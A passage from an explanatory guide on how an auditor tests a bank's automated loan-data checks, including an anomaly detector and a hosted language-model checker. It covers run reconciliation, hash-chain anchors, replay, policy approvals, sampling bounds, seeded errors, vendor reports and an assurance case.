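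International auditing standards are moving in a similar direction. The IAASB (2026), which writes them, proposed revisions in August and is taking comments until 15 December. The Australian standard-setter's summary, AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), explains that auditors would have to evaluate reliability rather than merely consider it. They would look at accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility, as far as each matters to the test. In its work plan, the IAASB aims to finish the standards in late 2027, and they would apply about 18 months after approval.

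Guidance on AI itself is still incomplete. Bacudo (2026) reports in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* that the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, advises auditors to find out early how much a company relies on AI in its financial reporting. The AICPA has not yet added detailed guidance on evaluating audit evidence from such companies.

### Reconciling scheduled and logged runs

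The auditor first compares the run records with the list of starts in the job scheduler, which the data-quality team can't edit. Suppose the scheduler shows 368 starts (365 scheduled runs and three reruns), but there are only 366 run records. The two missing records are both for reruns on 30 June, the end of a quarter.

A night without any run would mean that nobody had checked the file, and the auditor would look for the reports that used it. Unrecorded reruns are worrying because someone may have tried different thresholds and kept the result they preferred. The auditor should draw samples for the later tests from the scheduler's list, because a sample drawn from the run records can't include unrecorded runs.

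The PCAOB doesn't expect an effective control to operate without any deviation. A crash one night in August needn't count heavily against the bank if a full check followed the next morning, but two unexplained reruns before a filing should.

For each run, the auditor also compares the number of loans exported from the ledger with the number scored plus the number rejected. If the totals differ, the control didn't cover the whole file, so the bank's recall figure doesn't cover it either.

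### Verifying the hash chain against an outside anchor

The external auditor holds a copy of each morning's latest hash. The internal auditor should get all 365 copies directly from the external auditor, recalculate the chain from the stored entries, and compare the results with the copies.

If the anchors matched up to 13 June and failed from 14 June onwards, that would mean somebody had changed, added or removed an entry written between those two anchors. Earlier entries would still be reliable. If the bank restored the original entry from a backup and every later anchor then matched, the auditor would know that the rest of the chain was intact.

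The pattern of failure is a clue to the cause. A damaged file usually breaks the chain. If the chain is internally consistent but doesn't match the anchors, someone has recalculated the hashes, perhaps during a badly managed system migration or to hide a change. The auditor should treat the mismatch as possible fraud until the bank can explain it, and should stop relying on the affected entries.

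In this example, all 365 anchors match. The missing reruns don't affect the result because they never entered the chain.

### Replaying runs

Replay is the strongest of the PCAOB's four kinds of test, as long as the auditor controls it. The auditor should check the hashes of the stored detector and the stored loan file, then run the detector on the file in a separate environment. If the data-quality team ran the replay, it could copy the old results.

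Replaying the isolation forest takes only computer time, so the auditor may be able to replay all 365 nights. If that is impractical, a sample should include quarter-ends, the first run after every change of code, detector or policy, and some nights chosen at random.

| Failure | What it probably means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The replay won't start | The bank lost an input, the detector file or the software environment | Treat the stored result as uncorroborated, not as false |
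| Scores differ slightly but flags agree | Rounding | Accept if within the tolerance set in advance |
| Scores agree but flags differ | The run used a threshold other than the recorded one | Find the real threshold and who set it |
| Every run after one date differs | A software or detector change that nobody recorded | Review change control for that date |

Even if all 365 replays give the recorded flags, that is not evidence of good recall, because the replays miss the same anomalies as the original runs. For the hosted language-model checker, the auditor has to inspect stored outputs instead of replaying its runs.

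The PCAOB allows a shortcut called benchmarking for fully automated controls. The auditor can rely on an earlier test if the program hasn't changed since then and the general controls over program changes, access and computer operations remain effective. This works well for the null check but poorly for a forest that the bank retrains every month. Changing a threshold in a configuration file can also change the result while the program stays the same. The PCAOB gives the similar example of an interest calculation that depends on a rate table.

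### Matching policy versions to approvals

Each run record contains the hash of the policy that the software loaded. The auditor can compare all 366 hashes with the register of approved versions, then check that:

- the approval came before the first run;
- the approver was neither the person who requested the change nor the one who carried it out;
- the approval covers the code and detector versions in that run;
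- someone reviewed every emergency change afterwards.

A hash that matches no approved version means the software used settings that nobody authorised. The auditor should apply the approved threshold to the stored scores from those nights and ask the bank to review any loans that threshold would have flagged. An approval dated after the run could reflect an emergency change or an attempt to correct the records afterwards, and the time the register recorded the approval should show which.

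Some mismatches are less serious. In the policy example, two runs used version 12 after the failed update, although the register listed version 13. Both versions had approval, so the fault lay in the release process rather than in authorisation.

Suppose every hash matches and the approval record for policy version 12 lists only overall recall. The policy was properly authorised, but the approver may not have known that the forest finds barely half of the misclassified companies.

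### Tracing figures to their source

The auditor should trace loans in both directions. Tracing back from 25 loan entries in the filed capital report shows whether each has a genuine source. Tracing forward from 25 loan agreements can reveal loans that are missing from the report, which the backward test cannot detect.

The auditor must trace a loan back to the loan agreement, because the ledger itself can be wrong. Loan 48213, the company loan that a branch recorded as retail, would pass a check against the ledger because the ledger contains the same error. For collateral, the auditor compares the bank's value with the vendor's original file and checks that the file was up to date.

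A figure with no recorded source usually comes from a spreadsheet or manual adjustment. A value that changes between two steps without a recorded reason is worse, because the same unrecorded step may affect every loan. If a loan is missing from the report, the auditor should go back to the loan counts for that night.

Suppose 49 of 50 items agree with their sources, and the other has a manual adjustment with no end date. The auditor should find every similar adjustment, not just correct this one. Even 25 items without errors are modest evidence, since they rule out only failure rates above about 11%.

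### Repeating reviewers' decisions

Reviewers clear about 1,000 flags a night, or 365,000 a year. The auditor takes a random sample of 100 clearances and asks a qualified person to decide each one again from the loan agreement, without seeing the first decision. Another sample should cover corrections.

If one of the 100 clearances was wrong, that rate would mean reviewers clear about ten real errors a night, half as many as the detector misses. This estimate is very rough, because finding one wrong clearance in 100 is also consistent with a true rate above 5%, or more than 50 errors a night.

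The pattern of wrong decisions can help explain their cause. If they cluster on filing days, reviewers probably have too many flags to handle. If they come mainly from one reviewer, that person may need training, and the auditor should check that they had the authority to decide those cases. If many reviewers make the same mistake, the written rule is probably unclear.

### What a clean sample proves

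Suppose the auditor also draws 300 unflagged loans at random from one night and finds no errors. If 1% or more of the unflagged loans were wrong, a sample this size would be clean less than 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For a clean random sample of n records, a good approximation is:

highest plausible error rate = 3 / n

One per cent of 198,920 loans is nearly 2,000. If the check found 80 errors and missed 2,000, its recall would be about 4%, so the clean sample is compatible with a check that misses almost every error. The sample also does little to rule out smaller numbers of missed errors. If the file had 200, ten times the real number, a sample of 300 would still be clean 74% of the time.

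To limit the number of missed errors to 40, the auditor needs a clean sample of about 15,000:

3 / (40 / 198,920) ≈ 14,900

Reviewing a sample of 15,000 loans at four minutes each takes 1,000 hours. The sample would probably also contain a missed error. If the file has 20 of them, a sample that size includes at least one about 79% of the time, and finding one raises the limit from 40 records to about 63.

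The auditor could spread the work over the year by sampling 41 unflagged loans a night, which takes just under three hours. This gives an upper bound on the average error rate across all nights, which is useful for monitoring but can hide a single very bad night. A night with 2,000 missed errors adds only five or six to the nightly average.

Some errors can be found without sampling. Software can compare the borrower type on each of the 200,000 loans with the legal form that the bank recorded when the customer opened an account. Someone still has to investigate the mismatches, and the comparison misses any mistake that appears in both records.

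External auditors who use sampling should check which version of the PCAOB's sampling standard applies, because the index of its *Auditing Standards* lists a version that takes effect on 15 December 2026.

### Weighting the sample by score

The auditor can find more missed errors by sampling most heavily just below the threshold. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed errors are among the 10,000 unflagged loans with the highest scores. If the auditor reviews 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 188,920, the sample will contain about 1.5 missed errors on average, compared with 0.2 in a simple random sample of 2,000.

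Each error then has to count in proportion to the loans it represents:

estimated missed errors = sum of 1 / (chance of selection)

The auditor selects one in ten of the high-scoring loans, so each error found there counts as ten. An error found among the rest counts as about 189 because the auditor selects a smaller share of them. If the review finds two errors in the first group and none in the second, the estimated total is 20 errors.

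The estimate of 20 happens to be right, but it is less precise than it looks. The sample of 1,000 from the low-scoring group contained no errors, but the whole group could still contain up to about 570. A single error in that sample would have raised the estimate from 20 to 209. Many of the misclassified companies are probably in the low-scoring group.

The 2,000 reviews take about 133 hours. The auditor must set the groups and the sampling rates before starting, because stopping early or adding loans that look interesting would change the chances of selection and make the estimate unreliable.

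### Seeded errors

An auditor can measure recall with far less work by seeding, which means planting known errors, as the UBS researchers did. The auditor alters 200 loans in a copy of the ledger extract and runs the complete pipeline on it. This is harder than planting the errors just before the detector, but it shows whether an earlier step removes or disguises them.

Suppose the checks find 160 of the 200, which is a recall of 80%. The usual 95% interval is:

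0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) = 0.80 ± 0.055

Recall is therefore roughly 74% to 86%. If real errors resemble the seeded ones and reviewers find 80 real errors on a normal night, the detector misses about another 14 to 27.

| Kind of seeded error | Planted | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance 100 times too large | 60 | 60 | 100% | 94% to 100% |
| Accounting stage doesn't fit days past due | 80 | 68 | 85% | 77% to 93% |
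| Company recorded as a retail borrower | 60 | 32 | 53% | 41% to 66% |

Overall recall depends on the mix of faults the auditor chose. It would be 71% (100 out of 140) without the balance errors and 100% with only balance errors. The interval covers only chance variation within this mix, so it doesn't show how well the control would detect frozen feeds, duplicated loans or faults that nobody has anticipated.

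To keep the errors realistic, the auditor should take their sizes and patterns from past corrections in the ledger and record them before running the test.

Seeding can also test the reviewers. On each of 20 nights, the auditor adds ten of the altered loans to the normal queue without telling the reviewers which they are. If the checks flag 160 of the 200 altered loans and the reviewers recognise 144 of those as errors, the control as a whole has found 72% of the errors. The PCAOB's amendments require an auditor who uses one procedure for two purposes to achieve both, so the auditor must report the detector's recall and the reviewers' results separately.

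No altered loan may reach the ledger or the capital report. The auditor keeps the list of altered loans, blocks corrections to them, and confirms after each night that the bank has removed them all.

### Detectors from vendors

If the bank buys its detector from a vendor that withholds the code and training data, the auditor can still run the seeded test, since it needs only inputs and outputs. The vendor shouldn't see the seeded loans beforehand, or it could tune the detector to find them.

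An auditor can learn what a closed detector responds to by changing one field at a time. For example, the auditor could take 100 correct company loan records, change only the borrower type and its matching risk weight, and compare the scores before and after. If the scores barely change, the detector is unlikely to find misclassified companies.

Vendors often offer an independent accountant's report on their controls. The PCAOB's standard for internal control gives some weight to these reports, but only if they include tests. A report that merely describes the controls provides no evidence that they operated effectively. The auditor should also check:

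- whether it covers the service and controls that the bank uses;
- which failures the accountant found;
- which controls the vendor expects the bank to perform itself;
- how much time has passed since the tests.

If a vendor's report covers only January to September, the auditor has to ask what changed in the last three months of the year. The report may also cover only tests of access and change control, not how many wrong loans the detector finds. According to Bacudo, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants has published guidance on how a vendor's use of AI can affect these reports, known as SOC 1 and SOC 2.

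The PCAOB notes that benchmarking works especially well for purchased programs whose source code the customer can't change. That reasoning doesn't hold for a detector that the vendor hosts and can update at any time. The bank can detect silent updates by sending the same file of 10,000 loans every week and comparing the scores. If the scores change but the version number doesn't, the earlier tests no longer apply.

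The Federal Reserve expects banks to document, justify and evaluate any adjustments they make to fit a vendor's model to their business. A bank that raises the vendor's recommended threshold to reduce flags therefore needs its own evidence for the new threshold. Its contract with the vendor should provide for version numbers, notice of updates and access to a test environment.

### Independence and continuing monitoring

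The person who seeds the errors shouldn't be someone who built the detector, chose its threshold or has a bonus that depends on the result. SR 26-2 puts more weight on the rigour of a review than on the reviewer's place in the organisation, but it also warns about conflicting incentives between the people who develop models and those who validate them. A small bank could use a knowledgeable analyst from another team. An internal auditor who designs the bank's permanent monitoring will later have to audit that design, so someone else should be responsible for it.

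Several tests take little enough work to run all year. Software can reconcile the runs, compare policy hashes and send an anchor every morning. The bank can repeat the seeded test monthly and after every change to the detector, and repeat a sample of dispositions each quarter.

If the bank plants 200 new errors each month, measured recall can differ by nearly eight percentage points between two months through chance alone. Reusing the same 200 errors on the same background file removes this noise, so any difference comes from the system. But the developers will eventually learn to pass a fixed test, so the bank could use a fixed set to detect changes in the system and a new, secret set to measure recall.

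The PCAOB tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year to make them hard to predict. Staff who know the auditor always picks month-end runs may take more care on those nights. Auditors should also run a few tests close to the end of the period, because a test from March provides little evidence about a detector that the bank retrained in November.

### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that sets out each claim about a system, the evidence for it and the remaining doubt. The invented bank's assurance case could fit on one page.

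| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The checks ran every night on the whole file | All 365 scheduled runs have records, and the loan counts agree | Two reruns on 30 June left no record |
| Nobody altered the run records | All 365 outside anchors match | An entry could have been false when the software wrote it |
| The recorded settings produced the recorded flags | All 365 replays agree | Replay doesn't cover the hosted language-model checker |
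| The right people approved the policy | Every policy hash matches an approval | The approver didn't see recall for each kind of error |
| Reported figures agree with their sources | 49 of 50 traced items agree | One adjustment has no end date, and the sample is small |
| Reviewers usually decide correctly | 99 of 100 clearances were right, and reviewers recognised 144 of 160 seeded errors | Real errors may be harder to recognise |
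| The detector finds most errors of the kinds tested | It found 160 of 200 seeded errors | It found only 32 of 60 misclassified companies |
| Few errors remain among unflagged loans | The weighted sample gives an estimate of 20 | Hundreds could remain among low-scoring loans |

The evidence doesn't support the last claim. The auditor should either collect more or replace it with something weaker, such as "we found no sign of widespread errors among high-scoring unflagged loans". It would be a mistake to average the eight rows into a single score, since perfect hashes can't compensate for poor recall. The auditor's conclusion might read:

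> The checks ran on all 365 nights under an approved policy. They find about four in five errors of the three kinds I tested, but only about half of the companies wrongly recorded as retail borrowers. The bank shouldn't rely on the checks as its main control over risk weights. I couldn't establish the purpose of two reruns on 30 June, and the head of data quality must explain them before the next filing.

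The bank could respond by adding a rule that compares borrower type with legal form. The auditor would then test the rule's design with new seeded errors, and test its operation after it had run for a few months.
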